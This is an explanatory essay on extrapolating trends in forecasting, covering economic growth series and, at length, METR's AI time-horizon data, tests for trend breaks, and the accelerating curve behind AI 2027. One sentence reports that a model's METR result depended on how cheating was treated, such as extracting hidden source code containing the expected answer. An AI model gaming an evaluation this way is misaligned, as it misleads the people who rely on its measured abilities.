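For five years ahead, with *θ* at 0.63, *A*\* is 13.8. The variance of the error is then 0.0225 × 13.8/1.397 = 0.223, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.47. The central forecast is 0.82 × exp(−0.5), or $0.50. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, or 0.78 in logarithms, so its ends are the central forecast multiplied and divided by 2.17. For 15 years ahead, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the factor is 4.76.

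| Year | Central forecast | 90% interval if shocks are independent | 90% interval if shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.28 to $0.90 | $0.23 to $1.08 |
| 2028 | $0.18 | $0.06 to $0.58 | $0.04 to $0.87 |

With carry-over, the top of the interval is about 5 times the bottom in 2018 and 23 times the bottom in 2028. Yet the chance that the price will be above its 2013 level falls from about 14% in 2018 to 6% in 2028, because the accumulated trend grows faster than the uncertainty. A long-range forecast can therefore be fairly reliable about the direction of change even when the size of the change is very uncertain.

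### Simple methods, complex methods and damped trends

A line is a crude summary of a series, and statisticians have invented many more complex methods. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began comparing them in the 1970s, in what became known as the Makridakis competitions, or M-competitions. Entrants forecast a large set of series without seeing the later values. Armstrong and Green's *Forecasting Methods and Principles* describes a forerunner with 111 business and economic series, in which complex methods did little better than very simple ones. The first full competition used 1,001 series and the third, in 2000, used about 3,000, and simple methods remained competitive. In the second, Box–Jenkins models, a popular and fairly complicated family, had a median error 17% greater than that of a naive forecast.

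Exponential smoothing did well in these contests, though it is little more than a moving average that gives recent data more weight. If the weight is 0.2, the new average is 20% of the latest value plus 80% of the previous average. Of 32 studies that Armstrong reviewed, 18 found no gain from using more complex methods than exponential smoothing, nine found exponential smoothing more accurate, and five found the more complex methods more accurate.

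Complex methods did better in later competitions. The fourth, in 2018, covered 100,000 series, and Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won it by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network. Entries that used machine learning alone did badly that year, but in the fifth competition, in 2020, machine learning took the top places in forecasting Walmart's sales. Armstrong and Green knew of no case in which complex methods had matched simple ones in complex situations, but their review stops at the third competition, and that claim now looks too strong.

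However, the winning programs could learn from thousands of related series. Someone with a dozen yearly values for AI spending has no comparable data to train on, so the earlier results are probably more relevant to her.

One modest complication has often paid off. A damped trend shrinks the slope a little more with each step ahead. If *L* is the current level, *b* is the slope and *φ* is a number between 0 and 1, the forecast for *h* years ahead is

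*L* + *b*(*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ).

Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested a version that increased the damping when the trend was erratic. It substantially improved accuracy on the series from the first M-competition, especially for forecasts further ahead. Across ten comparisons that Armstrong and Green cite, damping cut errors by almost 5% on average and made large errors less likely. Damping works because a measured slope is partly noise and the causes of a trend often weaken, so a forecast between the straight trend and no change is a reasonable hedge.

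Damping a trend as a hedge can become a very strong claim when the forecast extends many years ahead. With *φ* at 0.9, the central forecast for solar panels would be $0.57 in 2018 and $0.40 in 2028, and the price would never fall below $0.33. The first M-competition tested forecasts of annual series only up to six years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in their undamped forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and somewhat slower progress than forecast after that. This suggests light damping at most for technologies like theirs, although their choice of technologies may have left out some trends that stopped.

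### How conservative to be

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School spent decades turning such findings into rules. He thinks extrapolation is most useful when a forecaster needs many forecasts, knows little about the situation, expects it to stay stable, or has reason to think the experts are biased. It also provides a benchmark for judging policy changes. Bias is a concern with technology, since for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

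Armstrong's main advice is to be conservative when uncertain. For a growing series, he suggests that this could mean extending a fixed yearly amount instead of a fixed percentage, which cuts the year-35 forecast in the earlier example of 7% growth by about two-thirds. But he also thinks percentages usually describe economic behaviour better, so a forecaster who follows him still has to decide which advice applies. He advises more firmly against adding acceleration to a trend. It improved accuracy in only one of eight studies and reduced it in five, though none of the eight concerned cases where one would expect acceleration.

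Another rule is not to extend a trend that contradicts what experts expect from its causes. In 1981, after three years of sharp increases, a simple trend in American petrol prices pointed steeply upwards. Armstrong attributed the increases to collusion among oil producers, which economists expected to break down, and drew a line that started at the 1981 price and returned to the long-term trend by 1987. That line would have been a good forecast of prices up to 1997. He drew it long afterwards, which weakens the example, but the economist Julian Simon had forecast at the time that resource prices would fall.

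In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) gathered the advice into 28 guidelines under the rule "be conservative". They define a conservative forecast as one consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. Such a forecast can predict a large change. For instance, if a poor country has just removed many barriers to trade, lowering its growth forecast would not be conservative.

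They report that ignoring a single guideline raised errors by more than two-fifths on average, but the support for individual guidelines is uneven. In eight papers, modifying the trend when a series was unstable reduced error by an average of 12%. They found only one paper on modifying the trend when the series is shorter than the period being forecast, which is common with AI, and there the reduction was 43%. They found no comparisons that tested the advice to use the longest relevant series.

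Critics have mostly accepted the individual findings but objected to combining them into a single rule. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, give two counterexamples to the rule and argue that forecasters must look at the data before choosing a method. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, question its scope and raise the problem of highly improbable events, which matter a lot for AI. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* warns that the word "conservative" may mislead and calls for more work on how the guidelines apply to probabilities and intervals.

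The broad definition also makes the rule hard to apply in disputed cases. Green and Armstrong used their principles to audit the warming forecasts of the UN's climate panel, and concluded that the panel had violated 72 of 89. But the physics of greenhouse gases is part of what we know about the climate, so a defender of the panel could appeal to the same rule. I find the guidelines useful as a checklist, but "be conservative" does not help a forecaster decide which knowledge to trust when a long trend conflicts with a theory of its causes.

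### What the interval leaves out

Published intervals are usually too narrow. In one study of extrapolations, cited by Armstrong and Green, the 95% intervals often missed more than half of the later values. One reason is that forecasters base the intervals on how well a curve fits the data used to fit it. In a study of telephone sales in three Michigan cities, 95% intervals calculated this way contained 81% of later values, while intervals based on the errors of actual forecasts contained 95%. When no such errors are available, Armstrong and Green suggest doubling the width of the usual 95% interval.

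A good fit is easy to get, even from random data. Armstrong once let a standard procedure choose among 30 variables with 31 observations each, all taken from a book of random numbers. It produced an eight-variable model with an adjusted *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A backtest gives some protection, but if a forecaster tries twenty curves and keeps the one with the best backtest, that result may also be due to chance.

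Even a correctly calculated interval is usually valid only if the model is right. It covers the noise around one line and perhaps the uncertainty in its slope, but not the possibility that the trend will break or follow a different curve. The two growth rates for AI computing given earlier, tenfold and twofold a year, produce five-year forecasts that differ by a factor of about 3,000. A forecaster who fits one of them and reports only the scatter around it leaves out most of her uncertainty. She should at least show the forecasts from every fit she considers defensible.

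Agreement among different fits may be weak evidence that they are right if they share an assumption. Lafond and colleagues found that when Moore's law overestimated or underestimated a cost, Wright's law nearly always erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Many AI forecasts use only the models that set a record, which often leaves very few data points. Armstrong considers extrapolation from fewer than five observations risky, and under Farmer and Lafond's formula the expected squared error is infinite with four values or fewer. A 90% interval still exists, but it is very wide. If the estimated standard deviation of yearly changes is 0.15 and shocks are independent, the interval for five years ahead, based on 34 yearly values, runs from the central forecast divided by 1.8 to the central forecast multiplied by 1.8. With three values, the factor is about 52.

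Records are also a biased sample. A model is more likely to set one if luck or a measurement error raised its score, so the latest record is probably a little too high as a starting point for a forecast. Records also rise when more models are tested, even if the models aren't getting better. If scores follow a normal distribution that never changes, the best of 10 models will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it. A chart that shows only records also leaves out the time since the last one. If the best score hasn't changed for 18 months, a line through the record-setting models will still slope upwards as steeply as before, so the forecaster should add a point for today at the old score before fitting the line.

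## Choosing how much of the past to use

Suppose a country's economy grew 2% a year for a long time and then 6% a year for the past ten years. A forecaster could extend the recent rate, the older rate, or some average of the two. This example comes from an essay by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The table assumes that the slow period lasted 30 years, so that growth averaged 3% over all 40 years, and that output is now 100.

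| Rate extended | Doubling time | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the older rate | 35.0 years | 122 | 149 |
| 3%, the 40-year average | 23.4 years | 134 | 181 |
| 6%, the recent rate | 11.9 years | 179 | 321 |

The right baseline depends on why growth rose. The fast decade may have been an aberration whose causes have ended, the country may have been catching up with richer ones, or its economy may have become permanently more dynamic. The essay warns that forecasters can usually rationalise whichever baseline they pick, although the rationalisation is often justified.

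Some evidence can help separate these explanations. If growth came from high export prices or rebuilding after a war, it should fall back once the cause ends. If the country is catching up, its income should still be well below that of the leaders, and growth should slow as the gap closes. A lasting change should show up in many industries and outlast any temporary boost. But according to Mendez, in *Converging to Convergence*, poor countries began to grow faster than rich ones as a general pattern only around 2000, so a forecaster who relies on catching up also has to choose which past period to base it on.

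### What one decade of growth says about the next

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how well a country's growth in output per head in one decade predicts its growth in later decades, using no other information about the country. Their data covered up to 142 countries. The correlation between growth in one decade and the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, and was lowest for the most recent pair of decades. It would have been 1 if the differences between countries had persisted perfectly. With one decade in between, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.28, and with two in between it was close to zero in the latest data.

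They turned this into a forecasting rule by regressing later growth on earlier growth. In its simplest form, the rule is

forecast = average + *b* × (past growth − average),

where *b* is 1 for a forecaster who extends the recent rate and 0 for one who ignores it. The estimates of *b* were around 0.3. The world average was about 2% a year, so the rule gives the imaginary country 2 + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 3.2%, close to its 40-year average. Booms lasted somewhat longer than slumps. For countries growing faster than average, *b* was 0.44, which would raise the forecast to 3.8%.

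Pritchett and Summers used growth over the past 10, 15 and 20 years to predict growth over the next ten. The longer periods predicted better in the 1980s and the 10-year period did better more recently, but none predicted well.

They applied this mainly to China and India, which many forecasters expected to keep growing fast. The table gives yearly growth in output per head.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
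| Actual growth, 2000–2010 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| OECD forecast, 2011–2030 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2013–2023 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2023–2033 | 3.3% | 3.9% |

Other official forecasts were similar to the OECD's. The Australian government, for example, projected that total output would grow 7% a year in China and 6.75% in India until 2025, as East Asia Forum (2014) noted in a response to the paper. The choice of rate greatly affected the projected size of these economies. If China had continued to grow at its 2000–2010 rate, its output would have risen from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033, compared with $21 trillion under the forecast in the table.

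According to official statistics, growth per head from 2013 to 2023 averaged a little under 6% a year in China and a little under 5% in India. Growth slowed in both countries, as Pritchett and Summers expected, but by less than their rule predicted. For China, the rule was still much more accurate than extending the previous decade's growth rate. This is only a small test of the rule, because it covers two countries in a single decade that included a pandemic.

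The rule's average forecast also doesn't show that fast growth in developing countries often ends suddenly. Brazil's economy grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated. Pritchett and Summers therefore advise forecasters to consider a much wider range of outcomes than usual. One version of their regression forecasts growth of 3.9% a year for China over two decades, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which implies a 90% interval from about 1.3% to 6.5%.

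Growth in the richest countries has been much steadier. American output per head has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, so a forecaster would have got similar results from almost any long fit period. For Denmark, Pritchett and Summers start from an output per head of $3,891 (in 1990 international dollars), which they date to 1910, and extend the 1890 to 1916 growth rate of 1.90% a year. They get $23,212 for 2010, close to the actual figure of $23,513. But they count only 94 years of growth. A full century would have given about $26,000, which is 11% too high but still impressive for such a long forecast.

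Such successes are weaker evidence for extending trends than they seem. Denmark grew at close to the world average, so extending its own trend gave nearly the same forecast as expecting a return to the average. We also call a country "leading" partly because its growth lasted. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, and extending its trend would have given a bad forecast.

### Three doubling times for AI

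Choosing how much of the past to use is harder for AI forecasters. Pritchett and Summers could compare many countries to estimate how strongly growth rates return to the average, but AI has only one history. The best-known data series on AI progress, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimate the length of tasks that have no reliable human times. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the logistic curve given earlier for test scores to the model's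 results. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its length, the model's capability is ln *h*, and the slope is *β*. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. For 80% success, the horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. Both horizons are measured in the time people take, and models usually finish a task several times faster, so neither number describes how long the model can work alone.

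In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the series with 228 tasks instead of 170 and published doubling times for three fit periods. We can compare them by forecasting the horizon on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. We start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 346 days earlier, on 24 February 2025, and which had a horizon of 60 minutes. With a doubling time of *d* days, the forecast is 1 hour × 2^(346/*d*).

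| Fit period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.4 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 6.2 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours |

Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, according to a March analysis by METR (2026). That is closest to the forecast from the shortest fit period and implies a doubling time of 97 days between the two models.

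However, this test has two flaws. METR had corrected a statistical mistake earlier in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The 60-minute estimate predates the correction and the 12-hour estimate does not, so they are not quite comparable. More importantly, the 89-day trend used models released well after February 2025, so a forecaster at the starting date did not have it.

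She would have had METR's first estimate, from March 2025, of a doubling every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. The seven-month rate would have given a forecast of 3.1 hours for Opus 4.6, and the faster rate a forecast of between 4.8 and 14 hours. The recent trend was more accurate here too, though its forecast was much less precise.

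A forecaster in August 2025 faced the same problem with more data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. GPT-5's horizon was then estimated at 138 minutes. Extending the 135-day trend from there to Opus 4.6's release date gives 5.9 hours, half the measured value. But the new tasks later raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes, and starting from that figure gives 9.1 hours. Much of the error therefore came from the starting value rather than the slope.

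### How firm the measurements are

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. METR's revision in January lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The old and new fits used slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the change mainly to the revised estimates. It thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. Each part of the curve also depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

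The end point is also uncertain. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which for Opus 4.6 would mean roughly 6 to 24 hours. That range includes the forecasts from the two shorter fit periods but not the one from the whole series. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, much closer to the 131-day forecast. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research problems on which the model did very well, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. If the model had succeeded on the few tasks of under 15 minutes that it failed, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

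One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that many people overstate its precision. But errors in the level of the series need not affect its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible cause of such an error, that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

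Estimates from the longer fit periods have stayed fairly stable as new models arrived. Poleg, who tracks METR's data on his website, lists doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, based on models released up to April 2026. That stability doesn't make either figure the right one for a forecast, because an average over a long period changes slowly even if the current pace has changed a lot.

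METR's more recent measurements do not settle the matter either. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed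 evaluations useful. Changing the tasks can change the slope, so a forecaster should refit the whole series on the new tasks instead of adding new values to the old line.

From a starting horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, METR's three doubling times from January imply horizons of about 160, 570 and 3,500 hours two years later. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly four weeks, 14 weeks and 20 months of work.

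### Testing for a trend break

A forecaster who thinks that a trend has changed can test whether two lines fit the data better than one by more than chance would explain. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. She fits one line to the whole series and adds up the squared errors to get *S*₀. She then splits the series at the suspected date, fits each part separately, and adds up the errors again to get *S*₁. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is large compared with the remaining noise:

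*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*k*] / [*S*₁/(*N* − 2*k*)],

where *N* is the number of observations and *k* is the number of values estimated for each part, which is two for a line with a level and a slope.

For the imaginary country, each part needs only an average growth rate, so *k* is 1. A single average of 3% is off by one point in each of the 30 slow years and by three points in each of the ten fast years, which adds 30 × 1² + 10 × 3² = 120 to the sum of squared errors. If growth also fluctuates from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 points, the denominator is 4² = 16 and *F* is 7.5. When there has been no break, *F* exceeds 4.1 only 5% of the time, so the test finds a break.

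But the threshold of 4.1 assumes that the forecaster chose the date before seeing the data. If she picked the year when growth seemed to jump, she in effect tested many dates and kept the best result. The largest *F* over all dates often exceeds 4.1 by chance. Donald Andrews worked out thresholds for this case in 1993. If she searches every date except those in the first and last 15% of the series, the threshold rises to about 8.7, and an *F* of 7.5 is no longer enough. With a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 4, *F* would be 13.3, which exceeds both thresholds.

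In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, subject to a minimum length for each segment, and then tests whether one more break would improve the fit enough to justify adding it. All these tests work best with long series, and they can find false breaks if the forecaster does not allow for shocks that persist from one period to the next. METR's series in January had only 11 record-setting models from 2023 onwards. Fitting two separate lines and an unknown break date requires estimating five values, which leaves little data for testing whether the break is real.

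### The 2024 break in Epoch AI's index

Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the combined scale of test scores that became the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted two connected lines to the scores of the best models and estimated from the data that the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration.

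Their method is cruder than the tests above because it uses the ratio of the slopes without testing whether chance could have produced it. In their simulations, when capability growth suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise. When nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a forecaster thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method never misses a real one. A reported acceleration should then raise her probability only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38), or 72%.

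METR's data make the break more believable. Ho and colleagues estimated how the scale relates to time horizons, and by their formula the slopes before and after April 2024 correspond to doubling times of 195 and 100 days. Those are close to METR's 196 days for the whole series and 89 days since 2024. The agreement is only partly independent, since Ho and colleagues used METR's data to make the conversion. But the ratio of the two slopes does not depend on the conversion, and the speed of progress roughly doubled in both series.

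A forecaster in late 2025 therefore had good reason to give the recent trend substantial weight. How long that trend would last depended on why progress had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, accepted the faster rate but expected a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027.

### Breaks near the end of a series

The latest claimed break shows how much a forecast can depend on the last few data points. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined index of tests, the ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both breaks are real, a forecaster who averages over the whole period since 2024 is combining data from two different trends.

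Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the data included three models Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos and growth at the old rate otherwise. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in thezvi's view, ruled out that explanation. The two readings give very different forecasts, because a single jump puts progress ahead of the old line by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope widens the gap every year.

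METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal, and the forecaster again has to decide which part of the past was atypical.

The safest way to avoid choosing a convenient break is to set a rule before looking at the latest data. A forecaster might, for example, always fit the last three years, or always average the forecasts from a long and a short fit period, and then backtest the rule on earlier dates. Averaging the logarithms of the 196-day and 89-day forecasts with equal weight would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours. That is well below 12 hours, but much closer to it than the 3.4 hours from the whole series. The writer Benjamin Todd has also made forecasts between the two trends.

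New data will eventually show which trend is closer, but slowly. Forecasts with doubling times of 196 and 89 days move apart by a factor of two every 163 days, so they take nearly 11 months to differ by a factor of four, which is about the full width of METR's usual confidence interval for one model. Forecasts with doubling times of 131 and 89 days take a year and a half to differ by that much.

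## Choosing between constant growth, accelerating growth and levelling off

A forecaster who has chosen a fit period still has to decide whether growth will continue at the same rate, speed up or slow down. The choice makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but over ten years it can matter more than the slope of the fitted trend.

### The three shapes as equations

One equation covers both constant and accelerating growth:

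d*y*/d*t* = *a* × *y*^(1 + *B*).

Here *y* is the quantity, *t* is time, *a* sets the overall speed, and *B* determines how the growth rate depends on *y*. Dividing both sides by *y* gives a growth rate of *a* × *y*^*B*. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is always *a* and the quantity doubles every (ln 2)/*a* years. If *B* is greater than 0, the growth rate rises as *y* grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

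Accelerating growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the date, we divide the equation by *y*^(1 + *B*) and integrate from the starting value *y*₀:

(*y*₀^(−*B*) − *y*^(−*B*)) / *B* = *a* × *t*.

As *y* becomes very large, *y*^(−*B*) shrinks to zero. The time to infinity, *T*, is therefore

*T* = 1/(*a* × *B* × *y*₀^*B*) = 1/(*B* × *g*₀),

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. If a quantity starts out growing 5% a year and *B* is 0.5, it reaches infinity after 40 years. At a constant 5% it would have grown only about sevenfold by then. Forecasters call the date a singularity, and since nothing physical can become infinite, the curve must normally fail before it.

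The date also follows from the doubling times. Doubling *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, so each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the last. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, *B* is 0.152. With that *B* and a first doubling of 4 months, infinitely many doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/0.1 = 40 months in total.

For levelling off, the usual equation is the logistic one:

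d*y*/d*t* = *a* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*),

where *K* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *K*, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is almost constant. The growth rate then falls towards zero. The curve is steepest on an ordinary scale at half the ceiling, which mathematicians call the inflection point.

The next table compares the three shapes. All start at 1 and take 4 months to double for the first time. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the levelling-off curve has a ceiling of 100.

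| Month | Levelling off | Constant growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 41 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 85 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 92 | 1,024 | infinite |

Three doublings take 12 months at constant growth and 10.8 months at accelerating growth, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. Ten doublings take 40 months at constant growth and 26 months at accelerating growth. METR's confidence intervals for a single model often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate, and the two growth curves don't differ by a factor of two until month 17.

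In practice, the curves are even harder to tell apart, because the forecaster has to estimate the doubling time from the same data. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months stays within 9% of the accelerating curve for its first three doublings. The ceiling is equally hard to estimate early on. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes the logistic curve's value from 7.7 to 8.0 in month 12, but from 85 to 341 in month 36.

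### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The best-known AI forecast to use an accelerating curve is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast started from METR's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025.

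Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure which shape the trend would take. Lifland gave 45% to constant growth, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to one on which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three shapes 50%, 40% and 10%. They also disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years.

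The table shows when each curve reaches those horizons, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. It leaves out the other parts of their model, such as the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

| Shape | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Constant growth | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | February 2031 | early 2039 |

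Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. The higher threshold delays the date by more than two years under constant growth, but by only eight months under accelerating growth, because the accelerating curve is already becoming vertical. That curve reaches infinity in December 2028, 45 months after the start, so no threshold could delay the date beyond then.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argued that the result came from the choice of function. The infinity date depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage by which doublings shorten. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fixed the shortening at exactly 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although it was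 one of the model's most important numbers. With their first doubling time, a shortening of 8% would move the infinity date to November 2029, and 5% would move it to September 2032.

A forecaster who is sure that growth is accelerating still has many curves to choose from. titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, each with three adjustable values, and they fit almost equally well. One had the same form as the curve in *AI 2027* and reached an infinite horizon before 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially but never reached infinity, and it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. titotal thinks METR was right not to fit anything more complicated than constant growth to only 11 data points.

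In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the data, but objected to the test with nanoseconds. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. The growth equation supports this, since a smaller *y* means a lower growth rate when *a* and *B* are fixed. If we follow their curve back to 15 nanoseconds, the doubling time is about 16 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 163 years instead of 45 months. But this doesn't answer titotal's other objection, that they had little evidence for the 10%.

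Their main argument for acceleration is conceptual. A model has an infinite 80% horizon if its success rate never falls below 80%, however long the task would take a person. An AI that was better than people at work of every length might meet that standard, and METR's original report made a similar point. Meeting it would not require unlimited ability, so an infinite value need not be absurd here, as it usually would be. If AI ever reaches that level, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

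The argument has two weak points. First, the AI might never meet the standard, because, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out, both people and language models tend to become less reliable as tasks get longer. The AI Futures Project thinks it more likely that an AI's success rate would level out above 80% or even rise, partly because it allows the AI more computing power for longer tasks. Second, an infinite horizon in, say, 2045 would be compatible with constant growth until shortly before then, and the AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable.

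It also argues that going from a one-year horizon to two years should take less progress than going from one hour to two, because long tasks all rely on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. titotal doubts this for language models, because they have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Lifland tried to put numbers on his own intuition without looking at what they implied for the model. His answers implied that each doubling needs about 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, but 30% less between weeks and years. A single percentage cannot match both, but he kept one for simplicity, with a median of 8%.

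Past data do little to settle the question. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds. If each curve is extended backwards from 15 minutes in March 2025, the accelerating curve reaches two seconds in mid-2019, and constant growth with a 4.5-month doubling time reaches it in late 2021. Constant growth with METR's original seven-month doubling time comes closer, reaching it in early 2020. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to models that old because METR tested them on a different kind of task. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the dispute is about how closely a curve should have to match past data.

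A better test is to compare how well different curves predict data that were not used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* did this for four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizons, apparently because of reasoning models. However, a series that switches once to a faster constant growth rate has also accelerated, and it would reach infinity by a finite date only if its doubling times kept getting shorter.

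Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller changes, have since moved Lifland's median in the original model from August 2027 to November 2029. In December 2025, Lifland and his co-authors released a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It puts the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, mostly because it predicts that AI will speed up AI research less before then.

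The shape of the trend still matters a great deal in the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, found that replacing accelerating growth with constant growth delayed his forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Constant growth with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He prefers the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, but doesn't think the speed-up since 2024 is good evidence for it. Progress on other tests sped up too, even though the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply to them, and he suspects that companies were rapidly expanding a kind of training that they can't keep expanding as fast.

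### S-curves fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* METR had reported that a logistic curve would have its inflection point far in the future. The three researchers fitted a logistic curve to the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2, released in February 2019, to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

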